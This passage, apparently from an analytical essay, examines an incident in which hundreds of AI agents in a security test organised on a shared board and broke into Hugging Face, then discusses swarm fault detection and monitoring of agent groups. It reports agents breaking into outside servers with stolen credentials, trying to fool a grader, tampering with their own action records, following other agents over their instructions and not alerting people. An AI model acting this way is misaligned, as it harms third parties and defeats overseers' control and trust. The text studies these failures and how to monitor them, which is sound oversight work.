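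The rules did not always work. One agent invited vetoes on a risky proposal, waited about 40 seconds and went ahead. Another found its work overwritten despite a HOLD. OpenAI quotes a complaint that one agent's programs were blocking a shared queue and that the agent had ignored requests to pause. Nothing enforced a HOLD, so it worked only if other agents read it and chose to comply.

These words are less arbitrary than the letters in the naming game. "Hold" and "veto" already mean roughly this in English, and nearly all the agents were copies of one model, so they hardly needed to negotiate meanings. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed far too cryptic to make sense on their own, and suggest that the agents' similar models and tasks gave them much of the missing context. If so, a group of very different models might have taken longer to organise.

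### A coordinator with a large budget

About ten hours after the first message, a new agent introduced itself on the board. It had the same task as the founder and a much larger budget, so the founder sent it a file of notes and let it take over the research. The newcomer thought too many agents were duplicating each other's work and began to hand out assignments.

One coordinator sent hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it made about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share was nearer 20% on 9 July and had fallen to about 5% by 11 July, when other coordinators were directing much of the attack. These figures are rough because they combine two ways of identifying an assignment. Agents also passed parts of their work on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work traceable to this coordinator.

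The agents divided up the work in other ways. Some looked for security flaws, some searched for credentials, and others concentrated on communication. During the attack, agents often specialised in what they called lanes, which the coordinators assigned.

Policy Tensor (2026), in *NO CONSUMER SEEK IDEA*, asks how such a hierarchy could arise in an essentially flat world, and compares the result to a "Big Man" society. Anthropologists use that term for communities whose leaders have personal influence but no formal office. The comparison fits a coordinator whose share of the assignments fell as its activity declined. But OpenAI had given the agents very different budgets, so they did not start out as equals. The founder handed over its research largely because the newcomer could run for much longer.

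### A shared mistake about the grader

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to get the flag for any task without using the intended flaw. They did not simply submit it, because they believed a grader would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had taken a shortcut. Some had found a description of such a check in the ExploitGym paper.

OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have submitted their flags on the first night and received full marks. Instead, they spent days trying to get past a check that did not exist, which led to the attack on Hugging Face.

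The error spread partly through the board, where agents told newcomers that the grader was strict. But several agents had read the paper themselves, so they might have made the same mistake alone. More discussion did not help, because no agent in the group knew how OpenAI had set up the grading.

The mistaken belief also gave the agents a common goal. A solution to one task helps only the agents working on it, while a way to fool the grader would help all of them. That may be why agents with hundreds of different assignments cooperated so readily.

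### Risking one's own task

Some experiments required an agent to risk its own result. For example, the group wanted to know what happened after an agent submitted its answer. A single agent could not find out, because submitting ended its run. In a group, one agent could submit and arrange for the information to reach the board, where the others could use it. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved several results this way that even a very long-lived single agent probably could not have.

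The main coordinator appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and asked them to volunteer. One agent agreed to try something that might end its run, announced the test and never posted again. The others grew worried over the next ten minutes and eventually warned everyone not to repeat the test. Another agent had promised to run a test but then tried to delay it by two hours. A fellow agent told it that its own task was already lost and that the result could "save hundreds". The reluctant agent mentioned a gut feeling against going ahead in its chain of thought, but decided that fairness required it to keep its promise. It probably ran the test, although the researchers could not confirm this.

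Many volunteers believed they had little to lose, because they had already seen the flag by a forbidden route and expected the grader to fail them for it. Agents with more at stake could be more careful. The agent that first suggested gathering information after submission prepared a test of its own, then cancelled it minutes before submitting. It estimated that the test had a more than 10% chance of spoiling its result and would help only if its existing approach failed, which it considered less than 5% likely.

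Still, self-interest doesn't explain all of the agents' behavior. One agent with a very large remaining budget agreed to end its run early after others urged it to. Agents also regularly shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some described this in their reasoning as altruistic. The researchers saw no clear cases of agents trying to benefit from others' work while contributing nothing. OpenAI had trained the main model to collaborate, which may explain some of this generosity.

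### How the group joined the attack

The agents used exposed credentials and software flaws to enter Hugging Face's systems. They ran programs on 41 of its servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained a limited amount of other internal data. Some also tampered with the records of their own actions.

On 10 July, only some of the agents were interested in Hugging Face. Early the next morning, one agent reported a first success. After another reproduced it and posted instructions, hundreds of agents stopped their other work to join in. Participation rose from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90%.

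That last figure refers to the 533 established members, which had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, so it means at least 480 agents. The total of about 700 also includes agents that arrived later, many of which joined the attack very soon after finding the board. The 533 counts all established members, whether or not they took part, although *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack* (Leech and Fraser, 2026) gives it as the number of attackers. Some of the agents counted as participants may have helped only briefly.

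AI analysts classified the reasons of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Reason found in the agent's transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared equipment or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
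| Resetting the program in its task | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Only a quarter of these agents had an assignment, so direct orders do not explain most of the recruitment. Reading the news seems to have been enough to recruit the rest. A message on a common board can reach every member, so ideas spread very easily. By the formula from the previous section, if 500 agents read a message and nobody checks it, the idea in it will tend to spread as long as each reader has more than a 1 in 500 chance of adopting it and passing it on.

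Some of the rush may have been herding, with agents joining in because others had. One agent recognised that the attack was outside the scope of its task but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." However, copies of the same model seeking the same information might also have reacted to the news in the same way without following each other.

### Refusals and objections

Not every agent cooperated fully. OpenAI quotes agents that found the board, judged the activity unethical and left. Wijk and colleagues describe one that recognised another agent's work on Hugging Face as malicious and decided to avoid it. Another kept using stolen credentials but refrained from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. Some agents took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

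The clearest objection came when an agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It worried that this would be manipulative, so it asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email, and the first complied. The agent that vetoed it appears to be the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials, so its objection to deceiving a person had apparently not kept it from taking part in the break-in.

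Group pressure could also override an objection. One agent paused because its instructions did not authorise harm to real systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorisation and continued.

Leech and Fraser estimate that around 50 agents declined to join. That is roughly the number of established members that did not take part, but some of them may have been busy with other work, so the number of deliberate refusals is unknown. Agents that refused by leaving the board immediately would also be hard to identify, since they wrote little or nothing there.

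No agent tried to alert a person. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered it. Some decided that reporting was not part of their task, while others saw no way to do it and did not look for one. A few raised their concerns on the board instead, as though the other agents were the proper authority. OpenAI's staff had received warning signs by other routes but did not recognise how serious the situation was.

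### The causes OpenAI names

OpenAI names four patterns of behaviour that contributed to the incident. The agents cheated to get higher scores, kept going when their tasks seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted goals from one another.

The evidence on impossible tasks is strong. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as one that some model had solved. Some of the 198 may be very hard rather than impossible, but the test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks cannot be solved in the intended way.

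Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join the board. They had more time to look around after ordinary approaches failed, and OpenAI had trained the main model not to give up. Some of its training had also rewarded cheating. In one exercise, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program found and copied the original, and received a high score.

The role of multi-agent training is less certain. OpenAI trains its models to divide work and exchange information through an official collaboration tool. It reports that in rare cases during training, agents without the tool improvised their own channels and were then rewarded for it. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI believes the agents had generalised from the official tool. This is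 plausible, but the company has not published a comparison with a model that had no multi-agent training.

The main model may also have learned about message boards more directly. According to a timeline by the software developer Willison, based on a talk by OpenAI researchers, the model began training on 11 June, when it could already read messages left by earlier models. The technical report confirms that the agents behind the July board had trained while the earlier board existed. Wiping the store removed the messages but not anything the model had learned from using them.

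Training may also have taught agents to accept one another's instructions. In an official team, an assignment from another agent is usually legitimate. On the board, agents received similar messages from unfamiliar agents and often followed them. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

For the test, OpenAI had left out many of the safeguards that its customers' agents run with, because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. In preliminary experiments after the incident, adding the standard instructions and software made agents over 100 times less likely to break into systems outside their task. This suggests that the models' behaviour depended heavily on their circumstances, but it does not show how agents with those instructions would behave once hundreds of others were urging them on.

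### Were they looking for answers?

The two reports differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report describes an attempt to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked. According to the AI analysts, this was the main motive for about 60% of the 100 agents in the sample, while about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

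The disagreement is smaller than it looks. OpenAI also says in its summary that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face because of what they believed about the grader, days after they had found the correct flag. A record of an earlier attempt might show an agent both how to solve its task and how the grader had judged the solution, so one kind of file could serve both purposes. Wijk and colleagues themselves found the two motives hard to separate.

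Their explanation is more convincing for the group as a whole. Many agents already had the flag and were confident that no legitimate solution existed, so stolen answers would have been of limited use to them. But many joined without a clear plan. One of the main coordinators hoped old records might contain something new and reasoned it had enough budget left to help the others.

Leech and Fraser go further and say that two-thirds of the new attackers were seeking power, based on the 66 agents that were interested in equipment or credentials. But almost all the agents in the sample also wanted something specific for their tasks, and credentials were a means of getting it, so the classification does not show that they wanted power for its own sake.

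### Swarm or tribe?

The agents sometimes called themselves a "swarm" or a "collective", and many commentators have adopted "swarm". *When Models Identify as a Swarm* argues that the agents' choice of word matters because how a model sees itself affects what it does. It does not settle whether the group was a swarm in the engineers' sense. Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, remarks that a swarm sounds scarier than a single program. According to the writer Rao, interpretations of the incident range from the birth of a machine civilisation to an ordinary security failure.

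In the *Fortune* article *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, Morris (2026) argues that the group was a tribe. Morris, a cultural psychologist at Columbia University, sees tribalism as a foundation of cooperation as well as a source of conflict, according to Brown Alumni Magazine (2025). In Morris's account, the members of a swarm respond to their neighbours without leaders or a shared script, whereas a tribe has a culture. Its members imitate their peers, which produces norms; emulate people with prestige, which produces shared ideals and a willingness to make sacrifices; and preserve the ways of the past, which produces institutions.

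Şahin's five criteria give a way to check the first half of this argument.

| Criterion for a swarm | The July group |
|---|---|
| Autonomous members that act physically | Autonomous, but acted only through software |
| Many members | Yes, about 1,200 |
| A few large groups of identical members | Mostly; about 95% of those in the attack used one model, but tasks and budgets differed |
| Members unable to do the job alone, or bad at it | Yes for several of the group's projects |
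| Only local sensing and communication | No; any agent could read the whole board |

The last criterion matters most here, because these agents could write to any member by name and send it long files. Nearly 25,000 of their messages addressed or replied to a particular agent. The group also had coordinators that planned several steps ahead and told others what to do. Morris is right that this group differs from a flock of birds.

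The evidence for calling the group a tribe is more mixed. HOLD and VETO were norms, since agents appealed to them, looked up precedents and complained when others broke them. Some agents made sacrifices and gave the good of the group as their reason, although they often gave up little. There is less evidence that they followed leaders with prestige. A few deferred to a coordinator or to "the collective", but the main coordinator's most obvious advantage was its budget.

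Morris's evidence for institutions is the weakest part of the argument. One example is a system of digital signatures that agents used to prove who had written a message. It appeared on 13 July, after most of the attack was over, and 19 agents had adopted it by the end of that day. They signed 429 messages, less than 1% of the total. Morris says the agents were responding to impersonators, but the known case began when an agent used another's name by accident. Morris also compares the agents' tampering with their records to the way people manage their reputations. But the researchers found that the tampering was aimed almost entirely at the automated grader, and they saw little sign that the agents cared what people would think of them.

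Duarte (2026), in *AI Insurgencies?*, reaches a similar conclusion about a different label by comparing 98 messages quoted in the published reports with sociologists' descriptions of guerrilla groups. The agents had names, leaders and recruits, and some deserted. But they had no position that continued after its holder left, and no cause of their own, since their goal came from the test. The sample is small, and it is probably unusual because other people had already selected the messages as worth quoting.

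Some evidence does favour Morris. The founder passed its research to a successor, and agents that discovered the board after 13 July adopted signatures that earlier agents had introduced. Practices could therefore outlast the agents that started them, because newcomers could learn them from the text that remained, without having met their predecessors.

Morris also thinks the agents repeated the steps by which human culture evolved, only much faster. A simpler explanation is that the models had learned from text written by people who already used vetoes, deadlines and signatures, and were then trained in teamwork. The agents only had to recognise when these practices would be useful, rather than invent them.

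The group is therefore best described as a loosely organised team that formed itself through stigmergy. Unlike a swarm, it had leaders, but it did not rely on any one of them. The main coordinator sent only about a tenth of the assignments, and others took on that work as it became less active, so removing it would probably not have stopped the group.

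## Watching the group: fault detection in robots and monitoring of agents

The group in the July incident began when an agent used a folder name to ask for ideas, which looks harmless by itself. Checks on single agents can miss a problem in the group, because each agent may act acceptably while the combined result is bad. Swarm engineers have built fault detectors that use the group's behavior to define what is normal. These work well while most of the robots are healthy, but agents may learn to misbehave from one another, so most of a group could be misbehaving.

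### Teams that behave worse than one agent

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks. In ten of them, a fictional consultancy advised a client on how to make or save money. Each scenario was based on a real case in which a US federal agency had acted against a company, so regulators had treated the profitable course as unlawful. The other two tasks were software projects. One was a news recommender that could gain views by promoting false stories. The other was a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

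The consultancy's agents had roles, such as research director or web-search intern, and emailed each other. A single agent received the list of roles and had to imagine the discussion. An AI grader scored the proposals separately for business value and for ethics, defined here as following the constitution Anthropic publishes for its Claude models.

In one scenario reported by Shen and colleagues, a bank wanted to earn more from consumer loans. A single agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 refused to target the most profitable customers, because it judged this to be predatory lending, and proposed programmes to improve customers' finances. It scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. A team of agents running on the same model proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them 18-month loans with automatic refinancing. The team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

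Single agents refused more often than teams, and a refusal received the top ethics score, but this explains only about a fifth of the difference in their ethics scores. On the AI grader's seven-point scale, single agents led by 2.92 points with refusals included and 2.27 without them. People who rated 74 of the proposals also found the teams' work less ethical, though by a smaller margin.

The teams' emails suggest how this happened. Agents with narrow jobs, such as projecting revenue, did them without considering what the proposal was for. Some agents with a wider view objected, but the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In the news project, one agent devised a strategy that maximised false stories and asked another to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced algorithm but approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict. An overseer who checked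 only the revenue projection would have found nothing wrong with it.

Better models can reduce the problem. With Claude Opus 4.5, the teams' ethics deficit in the consultancy fell from 0.48 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. It almost disappeared in the sepsis project but stayed at 0.14 in the news project. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics both alone and in teams. Teams are therefore not always worse than single agents, but a developer who tests only single agents cannot know on which tasks teams will do worse.

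### Sensible strategies that fail in large groups

A group can also do badly when its members never communicate. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used three games in which each player's interest conflicts with the group's. In one, a player either keeps a unit of money or contributes it, and the game doubles all contributions and shares them equally. In a group of four, a player who contributes a unit gets half of it back, so a player always earns more by keeping it. But if all four contribute, each ends with two units, compared with one if nobody does. In a group of 64, a contributor gets back only 1/32 of a unit.

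In the second game, at least half the players must contribute to prevent a disaster. In the third, players harvest a shared resource, such as a forest, which grows back if they show restraint.

Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote strategies in plain English and then turned them into code. For each game, each model wrote 512 strategies when told to be altruistic, collective or similar, and 512 when told to be selfish. Willis and colleagues drew groups of 4 to 256 strategies from these sets and ran 20-round games.

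Developers can read such a strategy before they use it, which is an advantage over watching an agent that decides as it goes. But good individual strategies do not guarantee a good outcome for the group. In the forest game, groups of four Gemini strategies did well with every mixture of selfish and collective strategies. Groups of 64 reached only the midpoint between the worst and best possible outcomes, even when every strategy was collective.

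In a further simulation, 512 users chose a model and an attitude for their assistants and tended to copy users who earned more. After 2,000 generations of copying, the groups' welfare, from 0% for the worst possible outcome to 100% for the best, was as follows:

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling contributions | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 57% | 23% |
| Shared forest | 91% | 15% |

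These percentages are not forecasts, because the strategies could not communicate or change during a game, and real users don't choose an assistant on earnings alone. But a developer who had tested only groups of four would have been far too optimistic about groups of 64.

Measuring only the group is not enough either, because the group's overall behavior can look normal even when individual members behave very oddly. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), cooperation in a group of language-model agents declined and then steadied, as it does in groups of people, although the individual agents did not behave like individual people.

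### A robot that stops flashing

Robots in the field often have no outside observer, so they have to watch one another. In *From Fireflies to Fault-Tolerant Swarms of Robots*, Christensen, O'Grady and Dorigo (2009) borrowed a method from fireflies that flash in unison. Each robot flashes at regular intervals. When it sees a neighbour flash, it brings its own next flash forward a little, and eventually the robots flash together. A robot that stays dark when its neighbours flash has probably stopped working. In tests with real robots and in simulation, the method detected failed robots correctly and in good time. A swarm with simulated self-repair could also survive fairly high failure rates.

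The method detects only robots that stop flashing, so it misses a robot whose motors have failed but whose lights still work. Such partial failures do the most harm. Software that runs a team of agents can likewise detect when an agent crashes, because the agent stops replying. This kind of check would not have caught the July agents, which were sending messages all the time.

### Behaviour that few neighbours share

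Tarapore, Christensen and Timmis (2017), in *Generic, scalable and decentralized fault detection for robot swarms*, looked instead for robots that behave differently from the rest. In their simulation of 20 e-pucks, each robot watches others up to a metre away and answers six yes-or-no questions about each one:

- Has it had another robot within 15 cm for most of the last ten seconds?
- Has it had one between 15 and 30 cm away for most of that time?
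- Has it moved?
- Does it change direction as it moves?
- Does it change direction when other robots are near?
- Does it change direction when none are near?

The answers form one of 64 possible patterns. Because the sensors are unreliable, neighbours exchange their answers and accept the majority's answer to each question.

Each robot then runs a small simulation of an immune system on the patterns it has collected, in which effector cells attack a pattern and regulatory cells restrain them. If many robots show the pattern, the regulatory cells win and the robot treats it as normal. If few robots show it, the effector cells win and the robot treats it as abnormal. The robot repeats this ten times a second for nine seconds and keeps the more frequent verdict. In the tenth second, the robots vote. Once a robot has received more than five votes on a neighbour, it records the result and passes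 it to the rest of the swarm.

Tarapore and colleagues gave one robot in a swarm of 20 one of seven faults. When the swarm was gathering, spreading out, flocking or driving to a landmark, it identified robots with motor faults and most kinds of collision-sensor fault 89% of the time on average. It did worse when a fault barely changed what the robot did. During foraging, for example, it identified a robot with a faulty range sensor only 1% of the time, because the robots made little use of that sensor. When all 20 robots were healthy, the swarm treated them as normal 97% to 99% of the time.

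The detector has no stored description of correct behaviour. When the whole swarm switched from flocking to driving towards a landmark, the detector adapted, and false alarms stayed at 1% or less. This is convenient for robots whose work changes, but it also means that the detector treats whatever most of the robots are doing as normal.

### Twenty members, healthy and then not

Suppose that 20 flocking robots can all see one another and two of them lose both motors. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can replace the immune simulation with a rule that a pattern is abnormal if fewer than a quarter of the robots in view show it. Each healthy robot sees 17 others moving and two standing still. Two out of 19 is about 11%, so it votes against both. Each broken robot sees 18 moving and one standing still, so it votes against the other broken one. Each broken robot therefore receives 19 votes, and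 the healthy ones receive none.

The same rule can work on 20 agents in a security test. It might check whether each agent has contacted an outside company or used a password nobody gave it. At first two agents do these things, and the rule flags both. Then the practice spreads until 18 agents do them and only two refuse.

| Group of 20 | What 18 members do | What two members do | Whom the rule flags |
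|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | Move with the flock | Stand still | The two broken robots |
| Agents, at first | Work on their tasks | Use stolen passwords | The two intruders |
| Agents, later | Use stolen passwords | Work on their tasks | The two that refuse |

If the group isolates the members it flags, it will remove the only two agents that are still following their instructions.

The July group came close to this. Over 90% of its 533 established members, or more than 18 in 20, joined the attack on Hugging Face, so comparing them with one another would have singled out the 50 or so that did not. Shen's teams had no detector, but they did much the same when they stopped writing to the agents that objected.

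Widening the comparison can help. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 700 of them, at most 3.5%, took part in the attack. In a comparison across the whole test, the attackers would have remained unusual throughout. A company can choose which of its agents to compare, whereas a robot is limited to the neighbours within its range. The wider comparison would still fail if the behaviour kept spreading, or if every copy of the model had the same fault from the start.

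### Wear that affects every robot

Most robots in a swarm can also go wrong without copying each other. In *Detecting and diagnosing faults in autonomous robot swarms*, O’Keeffe (2025) simulated robots whose motors and sensors gradually wear out or clog with dust, each at its own rate. Earlier detectors looked for a sudden fault in a few robots while the rest worked perfectly. When every robot is wearing out, no clear line separates healthy robots from faulty ones, and most of the swarm may be in poor condition.

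In O'Keeffe's method, a robot records its speed, turning and power use in samples of five seconds, and keeps a sample if it differs enough from earlier ones. About every 50 seconds, it updates a score for each stored sample. O'Keeffe (2025), in *Anticipating Degradation*, gives the rule for motors, which in simplified form is:

change in score = own match × (1 + memory bonus) − 0.24 × (sum of other robots' matches) − a constant

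The own match measures how closely the sample resembles the robot's own recent behavior, and the other matches compare the sample with the rest of the swarm. A sample typical of one robot and no others scores higher, and a score above 1 indicates a fault. The memory bonus applies when the sample resembles a previously recorded fault.

At 0.24 each, five other robots that match the sample as well as the robot itself does subtract 1.2 for every 1 that it adds. Without the bonus, the score then cannot rise, so six equally worn robots keep one another from being detected. A close match with a fault on file can multiply the first term by up to 2.8, which is enough to outweigh about 11 such neighbours.

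This detector is meant to identify wear early enough for a robot to drive back for repairs. Foraging swarms that used it kept, on average, between 70% and 97% of the performance they would have had in perfect conditions. In almost every case O'Keeffe tested, this approach worked as well as or better than shutting faulty robots down where they stood.

O'Keeffe warns that comparison with peers cannot easily detect a fault that affects most of the swarm, and that the picture of normal behaviour gets worse the longer worn robots stay in service. The proposed answer is to combine peer comparison with a standard that does not depend on the current swarm, such as the file of known faults. Other engineers have built such standards. Millard's detector, reviewed in O'Keeffe's *Detecting and Diagnosing Faults in Autonomous Robot Swarms* (2024), runs simulated copies of a robot's program and compares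 their behaviour with the robot's own. *Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* (2025) trains a neural network to estimate how likely a robot's movements are, and uses this to identify robots that work against the swarm.

An overseer of agents could do something similar to Millard by running a copy of the same model on the same task, without contact with the group. If the isolated copy keeps to its task and the group's members do not, the group is probably influencing them. But this comparison doesn't help if the copy would steal passwords on its own. The overseer then needs a standard set by people, such as a list of the computers an agent may contact and the passwords it may use. Such a list would flag all 18 misbehaving agents in the example and neither of the two that refuse.

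### What to count in a population of agents

Several measurements describe a population without requiring anyone to judge each agent.

| Measurement | What a change might mean | A harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Number of messages | Agents have found a new channel | The developer has started more agents |
| Who contacts whom | Agents with separate tasks are working together, perhaps under a coordinator | The developer set them up as a team |
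| Similarity of outputs | Agents are copying one another | They share a model and a prompt |
| Sudden change of topic | A new goal or idea is spreading | A server they all use has failed |

All four would probably have changed during the July incident. The agents were meant to be isolated, so the expected number of messages between them was zero, and the board's main topic later shifted to Hugging Face. But investigators only worked this out afterwards. Staff didn't notice the heavy activity that preceded the main board until 5 July, after it had overloaded the package store and stopped it from working.

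Simply counting messages can also mislead. In OpenAI's training run, unauthorised messages became more serious but not more frequent, so a count would not have shown the change. Interpreting similarity between agents requires a baseline from agents that have had no contact.

### A test for coordination without messages

Agents can coordinate through their actions alone, as Anthropic's sellers did when they matched prices on a public board. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, developed a statistical test that detects coordination without relying on messages. In the paper's task, ten agents each propose a whole number, and the sum has to match a hidden target. They learn only whether the sum was too high or too low, not what the others guessed or how many agents are in the group. If all ten react in the same way, the sum alternates between too high and too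 low. They do better if some make large changes and others small ones.

The test checks for synergy, which is information that members' actions carry together but not separately. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 at random, and the group succeeds if exactly one of them chooses 1. Someone who sees only one choice has a 50% chance of predicting the result, while someone who sees both can predict it with certainty. The choices therefore carry one bit of information about the result together and none separately.

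One of Riedl's measures for the guessing game is:

S = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(Xₖ now; V next)

V is the group's error, Xₖ is agent k's guess, adjusted for the target, and I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. If S is positive, the group's present error predicts its next error better than the members' guesses do when each is measured separately and the results are added up. S can be negative even when the group is coordinating, because agents that behave alike give the same information and the sum counts it repeatedly.

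To check whether the results could be due to chance, Riedl shuffled the data and recalculated the measures. Swapping guesses between agents removes any lasting roles, while shifting each agent's guesses in time removes the links between agents but keeps their individual habits.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. One contained only the rules, another also gave each agent a personality, and the last added an instruction to think about what other agents might do. Groups showed evidence of synergy with all three prompts. The guesses of three agents, taken together, reliably helped to predict the group's next error only with the last prompt, which also produced the most distinct roles. That prompt did not make groups significantly more successful. Synergy helped only when the agents' behaviour also overlapped enough to keep them working towards the same goal.

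*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) presents Riedl's work as a way to check whether a group is more than the sum of its parts. The test is less suitable as an alarm, because only about 3.5% of the individual games gave a significant result at the 5% level, no more than chance would produce. The evidence became strong only when Riedl combined hundreds of games. The test can therefore help a developer learn whether a certain model and prompt tend to produce coordination, but it could not have identified the July group. Those agents were also working on hundreds of different tasks at different times, so they had no common series of numbers to analyse.

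### The warnings that OpenAI received

OpenAI had several chances to notice the July group, or the activity that led to it, before the attack.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using an early message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Training and testing continued |
| 27 June | A security tool detected a scan of the internal network, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents that were using the store as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
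| 5 July | After the store failed, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator access | Staff took the store offline, blocked the known routes and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual requests from accounts linked to the store | Staff stopped the tests and, the next day, connected them with Hugging Face |

The last alert came eight days after agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face. By then, Hugging Face had publicly announced a break-in. OpenAI had asked the company on 17 July whether any OpenAI data was affected, apparently without suspecting its own agents.

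On 27 June the security tools raised an alert, and the responders who followed it up found the message board. But OpenAI says that in early July the leaders in charge of incident detection and response did not know about the board or see why communication between agents mattered. Staff treated a network scan, an outage and stolen administrator access as separate security problems. With a record of which agents were in contact, staff might have connected the three.

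OpenAI already had software that monitored its models' chains of thought, but used it mainly on agents that helped staff with coding, and much less on research tests. It has since expanded this monitoring, and says the current system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Agents first extracted internal data early on 11 July, so the page would have come by early on 10 July, before an agent posted the Hugging Face credentials on the board.

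This is believable, because the agents wrote openly in their reasoning about deceiving the grader. But the test favours the monitor, because OpenAI revised it after learning what had happened. OpenAI has not published how many other pages the monitor would have sent that week. A page also helps only if someone acts on it, and no one did on 27 June. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm.

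### False alarms, cost and privacy

Even an accurate monitor produces many false alarms when it watches a large population. Suppose a monitor watches 20,000 agents, catches 90% of those that misbehave and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Six hours after the first message in July, 76 agents had posted on the board. The monitor would flag about 68 of them, along with about 199 innocent agents, so only about a quarter of its alarms would be correct. Staff who investigated every alarm might soon lose patience.

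The total number of alarms is more useful. Without the group, the monitor would raise about 200, and chance would seldom change that by more than 30. A total of 267 would therefore be a clear sign that something was wrong, even if nobody yet knew which alarms were real. This assumes that false alarms are independent. If a server fails and thousands of copies of one model react in the same suspicious way, the total will jump for an innocent reason.

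Cost limits how closely anyone can monitor a group of agents. The outside investigation of the July incident used roughly $300 worth of access to OpenAI's models for each transcript it studied. Comparing agents with one another also takes a lot of computation in large groups. Riedl's groups of ten contain 45 pairs and 120 sets of three, while a group of 1,200 contains about 719,000 pairs and 287 million sets of three. Counting messages takes much less money and computation, so it makes sense to count them across the whole group and read closely where the counts change.

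Reading messages also raises privacy problems. Recording who contacts whom requires only the sender, recipient and time of each message, though even that can be revealing. To detect a change of topic, a monitor has to process the text, which may include a customer's emails or a company's unpublished code. Willis and colleagues imagine many people's assistants sharing one online service. No user of such a service can see the whole population, and pooling everyone's records would expose what each user is doing, but the company that runs the service can still measure the traffic it receives. Their method lets people read agents' strategies before use, which avoids some of this monitoring, but only for agents that commit to a fixed strategy.

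### Monitors that make the same mistakes

People cannot read millions of transcripts, so the monitor is usually another language model. It may accept the same bad reasons as the agents it watches. For example, the AI analysts in the July investigation tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they read about. Adding more monitors helps less than one might expect, because similar models make similar mistakes.

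A reviewer can also make a team less careful. Shen and colleagues found that reviewing agents often ran the existing tests and approved the work without checking whether it conflicted with their own work. They suggest that agents may examine their own work less closely when each assumes that ethics is someone else's responsibility. This reading of the transcripts is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

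Comparing a monitor's judgements with people's can reveal some of its errors. Shen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.57 between their AI grader's scores and people's scores. Both rated the teams' proposals as less ethical, but on a scale from 0 to 1 the gap was 0.43 in the grader's scores and 0.34 in the people's. The grader could therefore identify which group did worse, but an alarm threshold based on its scores would need adjusting.

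Some checks don't need a model's judgement. OpenAI is adding tripwires that rely on deception. A developer could, for example, leave a fake password that an agent might find but that no task requires. Any agent that used it would set off an alarm, even if many others were doing the same and their reasons sounded convincing to another model. But a tripwire catches only agents that trigger it, so it would miss a group that had only talked so far.

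## Limiting interaction: short-range robots and rules for contact between agents

Overseers who cannot catch every harmful conversation between agents can still limit how far the harm spreads. Agents that hear less from one another will probably also learn less, though robot swarms are a partial exception. In one well-studied task, a swarm was better at acting on new information when each robot could reach fewer others.

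### Fifty robots and a better site

Talamali, Saha and colleagues (2021), in *When less is more*, gave 50 Kilobots a site-selection task in which the best site could change. The arena was a one-metre square with three sites. A robot within 20 cm of a site received an estimate of the site's quality from 0 to 1, with a fair amount of random error. At first, the whole swarm supported a blue site with a quality of 0.6. Then a red site with a quality of 0.8 appeared, and the swarm was supposed to switch to it.

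Each robot wanders at random. Every half second, it broadcasts the location of its chosen site with a probability equal to its estimate of the site's quality, so robots that have chosen better sites broadcast more often. Every two seconds, it reads one message from a neighbour. If the message names a different site, the robot drops its own choice and heads for the new one. Further messages can redirect it on the way. It doesn't broadcast again until it has reached a site and measured the quality itself. A robot can also switch if it comes across a better site on its own.

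Talamali and colleagues compared the Kilobots' normal infrared range of about 10 cm with a version where every robot could receive messages from the whole swarm. They ran each version six times with real robots and 100 times in simulation. A run succeeded if, on average, more than 80% of the swarm supported red over the last ten minutes. Every short-range run succeeded, while swarms with global messages could not switch reliably. In a simpler simulation, with sites of quality 0.8 and 0.7, fully connected swarms of more than ten robots never switched.

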